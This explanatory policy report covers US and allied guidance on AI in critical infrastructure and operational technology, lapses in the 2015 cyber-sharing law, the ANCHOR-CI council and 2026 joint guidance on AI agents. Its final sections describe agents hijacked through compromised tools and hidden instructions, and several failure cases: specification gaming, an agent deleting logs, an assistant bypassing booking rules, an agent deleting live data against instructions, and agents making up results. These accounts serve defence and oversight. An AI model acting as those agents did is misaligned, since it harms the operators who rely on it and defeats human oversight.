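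The framework appeared nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. *DHS Releases AI Plan But Will It Stand*, an article from the same week, warned that the plan might be dead on arrival if Trump repealed Biden's AI policy. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order* reported. DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees the same day, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In March the department listed the AI board among the committees it was ending, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

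The framework was voluntary, so operators could still follow its advice after the order was repealed. WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) had described the framework to the water sector as a living document, which DHS intended to change with the industry. But DHS had now lost both the board that prompted it and the presidential order behind it.

### Nine agencies turn to industrial control

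Both frameworks were too general for an engineer deciding whether to connect an AI system to a turbine. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025, addresses that decision. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) issued it with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance creates no legal duty in any of the seven countries.

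The agencies focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents. They show where each is used with the Purdue Model, an old and still common way of dividing an industrial site's computers into levels. The table gives their examples in shortened form.

| Level | What is there | How operators use or could use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from these devices train models |
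| 1 | Controllers for single machines or processes | A small model spots abnormal readings |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | A model detects early signs of a fault |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including stored readings | A model predicts repairs or advises staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models help with office work; other models analyze plant and office data together |

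Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. The agencies describe this as common practice. They do not forbid an agent at level 2, but most of their advice makes one hard to justify there.

The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They overlap a good deal. Human oversight, for example, appears under three of them.

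### Drift and bypassed safety processes

CISA and ASD's ACSC include drift in their list of ten kinds of risk. Drift is the loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike the data it was trained on. Suppose a model has been trained to recognize how a pump vibrates when its bearings wear out. If the utility then fits a different impeller, the part that pushes the water, the healthy pump will vibrate differently. The model may raise false alarms or, worse, miss real wear, and its output won't indicate that its training is out of date.

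The agencies recommend setting safe operating limits, watching for changes in the model's output and checking that output against other evidence, such as temperature readings or what an engineer hears. They also advise operators to keep updating models with new data, but a model retrained every week on data from a slowly failing pump may start to classify the failure as normal. Operators therefore need to test each update against records of known faults.

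AI could also bypass a plant's safety processes. Many plants have a protective system separate from the ordinary controls, an approach engineers call functional safety. In a boiler, for instance, a dedicated pressure sensor and controller cut off the fuel at a fixed limit, whatever the main controller is doing. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around such protection.

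An attacker who falsifies the pressure readings that an AI system receives might get it to raise the heat. The separate controller would still cut off the fuel, unless someone had allowed the AI system to block "unnecessary" shutdowns. An operator should therefore not give an AI system any way to change or suppress the protective system. The agencies are less categorical, telling operators to write safety procedures that account for the AI system. They leave the details to each sector because a dam and a chemical plant have different safe states.

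### Language models and safety decisions

In the document's firmest statement, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false reading or explanation, and an engineer may act on it.

Two other properties of language models support the warning. A model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a safety engineer needs to know that a given pressure will always trigger a shutdown. It is also hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. The agencies encourage operators to explore tools that explain a model's decisions, but call it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT.

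The statement allows language models to advise. An agent could summarize the last ten alarms for a control-room worker, who then decides whether to stop a machine. But if the worker has thirty seconds and no other information, the summary more or less determines the decision. An operator that takes the warning seriously would show the raw readings next to the summary and not use the agent in emergencies.

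Progress in AI since December 2025 has weakened the argument that AI gives false answers more than the others, because newer models make fewer mistakes. But engineers require an emergency shutdown system to be more reliable than one that is right 99.9 percent of the time, and they have no accepted way to prove that a language model reaches even that figure.

### Getting data out without opening a way in

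Most AI systems need data from the plant, and many run on an office network or in the cloud. The simplest connection lets the AI system log in to the plant's computers and fetch what it needs. Anyone who takes over the AI system can then use the same login.

The agencies prefer a design in which the plant pushes data out:

1. A computer inside the OT network gathers the required readings, or a summary of them.
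2. At set times it sends a copy to a buffer, a separate server between the plant and the office that staff can audit.
3. The AI system reads the copy from the buffer. It has no account in the OT network, and the firewall refuses any connection that starts from outside.
4. The AI system sends its recommendation to an engineer, who makes any change through the plant's normal procedure.

For stronger protection, an operator can install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. An attacker who controls the AI system then cannot send data back through that link. The attacker can still send the engineer bad advice, so step 4 works only if the engineer checks the advice.

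Exported data also needs protection. The agencies single out network diagrams, equipment lists, safety information and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years. A single pressure reading soon stops being useful, but a model trained on millions of them may retain patterns that reveal how the plant works. Combining readings from many sites makes AI more useful but also gives an attacker a better target.

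This design rules out some uses of AI, such as adjusting a valve every second, because the model would have to send commands into the OT network or run inside it. For those uses, the agencies recommend that operators limit active control by AI without a person involved, because of concerns about safety and delay.

### Human oversight and its limits

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. For AI systems that only make recommendations, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are warier of AI that influences the controls directly, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. Where AI rewrites control logic, they want a person to be required to step in at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or two sensors disagree.

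Oversight depends on how often the system is wrong. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because false alarms can outnumber real faults when faults are rare. For example, a model might check a group of generators 1,000 times, with 10 of those checks coming shortly before a real failure. If the model catches 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other checks, it produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is real. Staff who investigate every alarm will soon want to stop, and the agencies warn that false alarms distract people and lead to further mistakes.

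Workers come to rely on a system that is nearly always right, miss the problems it misses, and forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI system's output against other instruments and to keep up their manual skills. This training costs money in years without incidents, when managers can most easily cut it.

Operators should log the AI system's inputs and outputs for later investigation, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The spring 2026 guidance on agents covers identities and permissions in much more detail.

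### Fallback and testing

An operator also needs a way to keep working when the AI system fails. The agencies call for a mechanism that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the change. A water plant might let a model suggest chlorine doses but go back to its old controller if a suggestion falls outside a set range or no new one arrives for five minutes.

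The fallback works only if the old controller still runs and someone maintains it, so the plant pays for two systems and saves less from using AI. Staff also need to know how to bypass or replace the AI system, and the agencies want those steps in the plant's safety procedures and its plan for cyberattacks.

The system first has to pass tests outside the live plant. The agencies suggest starting with simple simulations, which are quick to repeat, and then moving to realistic equipment that is not in service. Simulated controllers can save time where physical effects don't matter. The operator should try the system in production only after these tests, and should keep testing it there. Engineers should check for delays and problems with existing equipment as well as wrong answers, because a correct command can still damage a machine if it arrives two seconds late.

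### What to demand from vendors

An operator may acquire AI without choosing it, because some makers of industrial equipment now build it into their devices. Some of those devices need an internet connection to work, which conflicts with the advice to keep outsiders out of the OT network.

CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want operators to use their contracts to make vendors disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models run and which software components they include. Vendors should also let operators turn AI features off, and say whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. The contract should state where the operator's data goes and whether the vendor may train models on it.

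Vendors commonly tell customers about security flaws, but the agencies also want contracts to require vendors to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would include a model recommending an unsafe setting even when no attacker is involved. It is unclear whether the 2015 sharing law protects such warnings, and a contract clause could partly make up for that uncertainty, at least between a vendor and its own customers.

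### The principles applied to one generator

Suppose a water company owns a large generator that keeps its pumps running during power cuts. A vendor offers to predict the generator's breakdowns. The vendor's cloud would connect permanently to the generator's controller, and an agent would read the predictions, explain them and take the generator out of service when a fault seemed likely.

The company first has to ask whether it needs AI. Fixed vibration limits and a yearly inspection may be enough. In the agencies' own example, a fictional generator, the goal is to detect failures 30 days ahead. Success would mean 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Data collection must stay within 80 percent of the network's capacity, and false alarms must be rare. These figures are illustrations, but a company that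 writes down its own targets before buying will find it easier to cancel a disappointing project.

In their example, the agencies name only one risk of bad predictions, that the water company might replace parts too early. A missed fault seems worse, because if engineers trust the model and inspect the generator less often, it may fail during a power cut, when the company needs it. The company should add a limit on missed faults and keep some of its inspections.

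Next, a buffer replaces the vendor's permanent connection to the controller. Once an hour, the controller sends vibration, temperature and running hours to the buffer, where the vendor's model reads them. Hourly data is enough for a prediction 30 days ahead. Anyone who breaks into the vendor therefore no longer gets a permanent connection to the controller.

The agent still explains predictions but can no longer stop the generator. It drafts a work order, and an engineer tests the bearing with a handheld meter before approving the order. A simple statistical check flags predictions far outside the usual range, and the company logs every input and output. If the data stops arriving or too many predictions prove wrong, the company goes back to servicing the generator based on its running hours. The generator's protection against overheating and overspeed works as before, with no link to the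 AI system.

The company gets a slower and less automatic service than the vendor offered. This makes little difference for faults that develop over weeks. Neither version would be suitable for a fault that develops in seconds, which the conventional protection has to handle.

### Reactions and remaining gaps

Marcus Fowler, the head of Darktrace Federal, was one of two security vendors quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. He praised the guidance for its attention to unusual behavior and its move away from fixed thresholds. Darktrace contributed to the guidance and sells software that detects unusual behavior, so his praise is weak evidence of the guidance's quality. Fowler also said the agencies encourage "caution" about relying on language models for safety decisions, but their own wording is stronger.

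James Maude of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling access, more usefully recommended reducing standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it, so that a stolen identity gives access to fewer systems. The agencies recommend access controls in general terms but give much more detail on how to separate networks. An operator could follow their advice on data flows and still give an AI system's account far too much access on the office network.

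Neither comment comes from someone who runs a plant. Operators did have some influence on the text, since the agencies thank the oil company BP and unnamed Australian infrastructure organizations for their contributions. The other five contributors they name, including Nozomi Networks and Cisco, sell security or networking products.

The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office systems, that AI may not meet the safety certifications OT requires, and that auditors may be unable to trace its decisions. For now, they refer operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, which cover AI security but not industrial control specifically.

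Cost is also a problem. The guidance makes dozens of recommendations without ranking them, and a small water utility cannot afford a test plant, a one-way link and a team to watch the logs. NSA (2025) made a start on setting priorities by highlighting six measures in its announcement, including adopting AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. For many small utilities, that probably means leaving AI out of OT, which is reasonable and by far the cheapest option.

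NIST began to address the gaps in April 2026. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a "profile", a version of the AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, and promised to consider old equipment and limited resources. They asked operators to report where existing advice is contradictory or confusing, and where practical advice is missing.

They are also more ambitious about what AI might do. Their examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested limits, and autonomous vehicles with fail-safe controllers. By contrast, the advice of December 2025 was to limit active control without a person involved. An agent that disconnects a hacked controller within seconds may stop an attack, but it may also stop the pump that the controller runs. Operators still need a rule for when an agent may disconnect a controller on its own.

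## Lapsed protections and planned replacements, 2025 to mid-2026

Even an operator that tests its AI systems carefully needs other organizations to warn it about new attacks. The US system for sharing these warnings weakened from March 2025, while attackers were starting to use AI agents. DHS closed the council where operators and officials had met in private, CISA lost staff, and Congress let the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information expire.

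### The end of CIPAC

DHS announced in November 2024 that it had renewed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) charter (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2024). Four months later Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, closed the council. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little reason beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats.

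Each of the 16 sectors has a coordinating council of companies and trade associations that represents it. The councils could still meet among themselves, but if they gave federal officials joint advice, they now risked triggering the law that requires advisory meetings to be public. JCDC and similar centers at the Department of Energy and the NSA kept working with companies. According to CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA official, none of these centers replaced the councils as a steady forum for advice.

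Some sectors then stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with officials, according to several industry representatives. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cybersecurity working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. This is the clearest reported case of a sector sharing less, and the brief attributes it to the end of CIPAC rather than the lapse of the 2015 sharing law.

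### Fewer people at CISA, less money for states

In autumn 2025 Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reported that the administration had dismissed hundreds of CISA employees, diverted funding and proposed further cuts. The stated aim was to refocus the agency on critical infrastructure. But Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC (Health-ISAC), said meetings with CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services had become less frequent.

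By February 2026 CISA was trying to rebuild its workforce. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September that he needed people who could "pivot from day to day". Generalists let a small agency cover more sectors, but a utility whose AI agent has sent a strange command to a pump may need to talk to a specialist in that equipment.

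Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST now gives context for only some of the software vulnerabilities it lists (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Without that context, operators have to work out for themselves how serious a flaw is. Daniel attributed both changes to lower federal staffing and spending on cybersecurity.

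State and local governments, many of which run water systems, also lost federal money. They share warnings through the Multi-State ISAC, which belongs to the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. CISA's funding agreement for the ISAC ended on September 30, 2025, and the center turned to membership fees. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*).

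The Center for Internet Security has also partnered with OpenAI on a pilot in which local governments and infrastructure organizations will use the company's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Such tools might save those employees time, but an AI system that examines one town's computers has no information about attacks on other towns unless someone shares it.

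### The 2015 sharing law lapses twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed when its original term ended on September 30, 2025. The law that reopened the federal government on November 12 revived it through January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending bill on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the bill changed only the act's end date.

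The third extension came in time to prevent a gap. It moved the end date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026).

The law was therefore still in force in early December 2026. On December 8, three days before it was due to expire, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap that would extend it and fund the government through March 19. Matishak (2026) wrote in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law had already lapsed "a handful of times", but the dates above show two lapses, as does Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

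Suppose a water utility had discovered in October 2025 that its maintenance agent was following instructions hidden in a pump manual. The utility could still have warned CISA and other utilities, because the lapse did not ban sharing. But it could not have relied on a court to dismiss a customer's lawsuit over the warning. Privacy statutes would have applied in full, and a journalist might have obtained the warning through a records request. The law still protects anything a company shared before an expiry date, so the lapse affected only new reports.

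The utility would probably have received protection later. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the February extension as retroactive to the first expiry. But the utility's lawyers could not have known in October that Congress would do this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to make long-term plans for lawful sharing. For example, a utility that wants a three-year agreement to exchange warnings with its agent's developer has to allow for the law expiring within months.

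The technology behind the government's automated exchange could continue through a lapse because DHS was already working on it under other legal authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Service also warned that the market in which companies pay others to guard their networks might collapse without the 2015 law's explicit permissions. The lapses were too short to test that prediction.

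Meanwhile, AI was making attackers faster. On November 13, 2025, the day after Congress revived the law, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations.

### Whether companies shared less during a lapse

Before the first lapse, Digital Health Insights repeated the most alarming forecast in circulation, an industry estimate that sharing could fall by as much as 80 percent. The groups that made such warnings wanted Congress to renew the law.

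In October 2026, Daniel described a much smaller effect. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. His evidence is also limited. The alliance's members are mostly security companies, whose business includes threat information, so they have more reason to keep sharing than a hospital or a water utility. The law had also been back in force for most of the year before he spoke.

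A real decline in sharing would be hard to attribute to the law's expiry alone, because CIPAC had closed six months before the first lapse, CISA had lost staff, and the government shutdown began as the law expired. Companies that told CISA less that October may have done so because fewer staff were available to talk to them. The evidence suggests that existing partners mostly kept sharing, though the lapse may have deterred new ones.

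### Why Congress has not passed a longer renewal

A long-term renewal has support from both parties, business groups and the Trump administration. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035. One would make no other changes. The other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have covered the lapse retroactively and renamed the program.

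On September 3, 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to renew the law through 2035 with some changes. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describes one change that would give DHS 90 days to prepare a plan for explaining the law to small or rural operators, which often lack security staff. The full House had not voted on the bill by October 2026.

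Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how those companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the law with the agency, which has the same initials. The law covers technical information about attacks, not the removal of posts, so Paul's amendment would deal with a separate problem. As chairman, though, he could insist on settling both together.

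In November 2026 business groups tried a different approach, asking Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill, which lawmakers treat as must-pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups included banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Prospects for renewal may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's simple ten-year extension, to replace Paul as chair.

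Supporters still have to decide whether to update the law for AI now or later. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats by name. He proposes a medium-term renewal without changes, to give lawmakers time to write the new definitions. A simple ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty but remove the deadline that forces Congress to revisit the definitions.

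The options listed by the Congressional Research Service include clarifying the law's definitions and requiring some companies to share threat information. The law names industrial control systems, so the Service overstates the gap when it says the current definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology (OT).

### ANCHOR-CI replaces CIPAC

DHS had nearly finished a replacement for CIPAC by January 2026, but leadership turmoil delayed it. On July 1, after Markwayne Mullin had succeeded Noem as secretary, DHS published the notice founding the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils give the secretary collective advice through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026).

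| | CIPAC (2006–2025) | ANCHOR-CI (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Councils | Mainly one set for each sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
| Choice of members | Industries chose their own representatives | CISA's director approves members and can add others |
| Open-meetings law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Protection from liability | Industry says it had this | None in the founding notice |

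DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it for any number of further two-year terms. Its members must include organizations of different sizes and locations, and the regional councils must give rural operators access.

CISA's control over membership is the largest change in how the councils work. FDD thinks it could let the agency bring people together faster when a threat emerges, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. It could also make the councils less independent, because a company may hesitate to criticize the agency that approves its seat. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a nonprofit for cross-sector cooperation, points out that the notice omits many details in CIPAC's charter, such as rules on ethics, meetings and records. CISA is apparently leaving those for later bylaws.

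The notice exempts the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because they will discuss sensitive matters, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. They can therefore meet without announcing it publicly. But the exemption doesn't cover requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so someone could still ask for a council's records. If the water utility described its agent's weakness in a paper for the council, it would need another legal ground to keep the paper confidential. The 2015 sharing law, if in force, would provide one for any part that qualified as a cyber threat indicator.

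### The dispute over liability

Weiss objected that ANCHOR-CI leaves out the legal protection that companies valued most. He said industry leaders had "counted on the legal protections" in CIPAC when they discussed weaknesses candidly, and that the government needs to address the legal risks that discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* names antitrust and regulatory action as the main risks. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC shared Weiss's concern and also criticized the limited terms.

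FDD says the new body, ANCHOR-CI, preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but Health-ISAC and Smart Cities Dive say it drops protection from liability. FDD may mean the exemption from the open-meetings law, which both bodies have.

It is also unclear how much protection CIPAC gave. A former DHS official told CyberScoop's *Sources* in January 2026 that CIPAC shielded "one-to-many" conversations, in which a company speaks to several agencies and other companies at once. The official said the 2015 sharing law covers only talks between one company and the government, but the law also protects companies that share with each other. Its more important limit is that it covers indicators and defensive measures, and not a general discussion of, say, which pumping stations would fail if an AI agent stopped working.

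Congress never wrote CIPAC into law. It let DHS exempt advisory bodies from the open-meetings law, but a department generally cannot use a charter to block customer lawsuits or state investigations. CIPAC may have protected companies mainly by keeping what they said out of public view. If so, ANCHOR-CI offers much of the same protection, and the stronger legal protection Weiss wants would require an act of Congress.

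In January the administration was still deciding when liability protection would apply, and the July notice provided none. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* presents the government's case for ANCHOR-CI, which is that the new body would build on CIPAC's lessons and reach more organizations. Andersen argued in February that CIPAC's charter had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity, and that the replacement would let CISA form groups on particular subjects, such as OT.

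This is an advantage for AI agents because a cross-sector council could bring together a model's developer, the firm that builds agents on it, and the banks and utilities that use them. But wider participation does not answer Weiss's objection, and may strengthen it, since each additional participant could leak what is shared.

### The proposed center for AI threats

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a more specialized body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. DHS was to lead the work with NIST's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn operators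 about malicious software that acts on its own or flaws in models.

On February 3, 2026, Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said that a "pre-decisional memo" on the center was going through the government, but he gave no launch date. Officials were considering several options and had not decided how much government or industry should lead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. There was still no public sign in early December that the center had opened. A private organization separate from the government's project also uses the name AI-ISAC.

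*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper from the ISAC for information technology companies (IT-ISAC), argues that a new center is unnecessary because AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, exchange warnings with each other and know their own sectors, and the government could share any information it has about such threats with them now. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete for its members and for federal attention. Even so, its argument is convincing for ordinary attacks that criminals speed up with AI, because defenders can often respond the same way regardless. A hospital, for example, can block a fraudulent email without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

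The argument is weaker for attacks on the AI systems that operators use. Suppose a bank and a water utility rent agents built on the same model, and the same hidden instruction works against both. Each reports to its own sector's center, where the incident may look isolated. The model's developer can compare misuse across many customers and may be able to fix the weakness for all of them. A center that includes AI developers could connect the two reports much sooner. Existing ISACs could do this too if they admitted the developers and agreed on a common way to report such incidents. The case for a new center depends on whether they would do so.

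Andersen wanted to design the center well enough that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". In July 2026, while the government was still deciding, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an AI threat fusion center, after Anthropic had slowed the release of a model because of its hacking ability. That month the government also announced that it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The government's clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, has a narrower job than the AI-ISAC would have had.

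In August an industry alliance that includes the chipmaker NVIDIA announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a way to share threat information about AI agents. An operator that wants to report a hijacked agent may therefore soon have to choose between its sector's ISAC, CISA and a private exchange.

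## The first joint guidance on AI agents, spring 2026

In spring 2026, six government agencies published advice on how to keep attackers from hijacking AI agents and limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the first joint guidance on agents from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30 and CISA (2026) on May 1. The guidance has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

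The agencies address agents in IT environments and refer readers to the December 2025 OT principles for governance inside a plant. Their main advice is that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since dropping an unnecessary form may be safer than automating it.

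This advice fits awkwardly with the rest of the document. The agencies begin by noting that AI agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defense, and they later explain how to approve high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect many organizations to go beyond low-risk tasks. They also leave each organization to decide which tasks are low-risk.

### Five kinds of failure

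The agencies sort the dangers into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

An agent's privileges are what its accounts allow it to do. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted account did everything. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with little access has tricked it into using its greater access for them. An attacker may also impersonate an agent by stealing its password or key.

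**Design and configuration.** A customer-service agent sorts support requests and looks up accounts. The system checks the agent's permissions once, at startup, and saves the result. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component from an outside supplier, those permissions may no longer be safe, but the agent still relies on the saved result and can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The agent is also not properly separated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too.

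**Behavior.** An agent may do something its operator did not intend, with or without an attacker. In one example from the agencies, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply one and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies also describe "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

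Such failures have already occurred. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian agency responded with a reminder of the spring guidance. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a more damaging failure, which a company founder had disclosed that spring. An agent trying to fix a problem deleted the company's live data, although it had been instructed not to guess or run destructive commands.

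Some failures are structural, meaning they come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' example, a planning agent, a search agent and an agent that carries out tasks keep passing an unclear job back and forth until the system runs short of computing power. Some steps then fail, an agent makes up the missing results, and the others accept them as true. One agent also picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that persuasively described tools get picked more often. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a tool with a familiar name and an appealing description.

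Accountability can be difficult when several agents share a task. Suppose they together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent saw only part of the task and kept its own records, so the company can't tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Running the task again may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same request. Poor records therefore make it hard to prevent further mistakes.

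These categories overlap. The agencies classify the deletion of the firewall logs as a behavior failure, but narrower permissions would have prevented it. The list is more useful for finding weaknesses before launch than for classifying an incident afterward.

### Identities, credentials and permissions

The agencies' design advice is for developers, their development advice is for developers and vendors, and their advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. A utility that rents an agent cannot redesign it, but it can ask the vendor whether the product has the recommended features.

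The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys to prove that identity to other systems. If an agent uses an employee's login, which is often easier to arrange, the logs do not show which of the two did something, and the operator cannot shut out the agent without shutting out the employee. The operator keeps a register of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent not on it.

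The agencies also want operators to replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends. For example, an agent that has to update one repair ticket would get a digital token from a separate identity service. The token works only for that ticket and expires after ten minutes, so a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. For sensitive actions, the service issues the token only when the agent needs it.

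Short-lived credentials give little protection if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, because an agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 actions in ten minutes. Least privilege matters more in that case, because it limits what the agent can do. The agencies recommend a central service that checks every request against current rules, which would have prevented the failure in the customer-service example. They also say agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

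The guidance also recommends that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. This detects software tampering but not prompt injection, because an agent hijacked this way still runs its original code.

### Testing and a gradual start

The agencies recommend testing agents during development in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no real harm. Specialists should try to trick the agent into misbehaving, and developers should test it with different tools and degrees of independence. The agencies also recommend filtering what the agent reads, which they say can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

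They also advise splitting work among agents with narrow roles, such as a "Reader" that takes in information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions. The Reader can then process an email containing a hostile instruction without being able to act on it. The split helps only if the operator also controls what passes between the two agents, because the Reader might copy the instruction into its summary.

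Deployment should start small. A utility might have an agent summarize repair tickets for two months, then draft work orders, and later schedule routine inspections. After each stage, the utility decides whether to expand, maintain or reduce the agent's access. The agencies want the agent to stop and ask a person by default when it is uncertain. This mainly protects against ordinary confusion, because a planted instruction may not make the agent uncertain.

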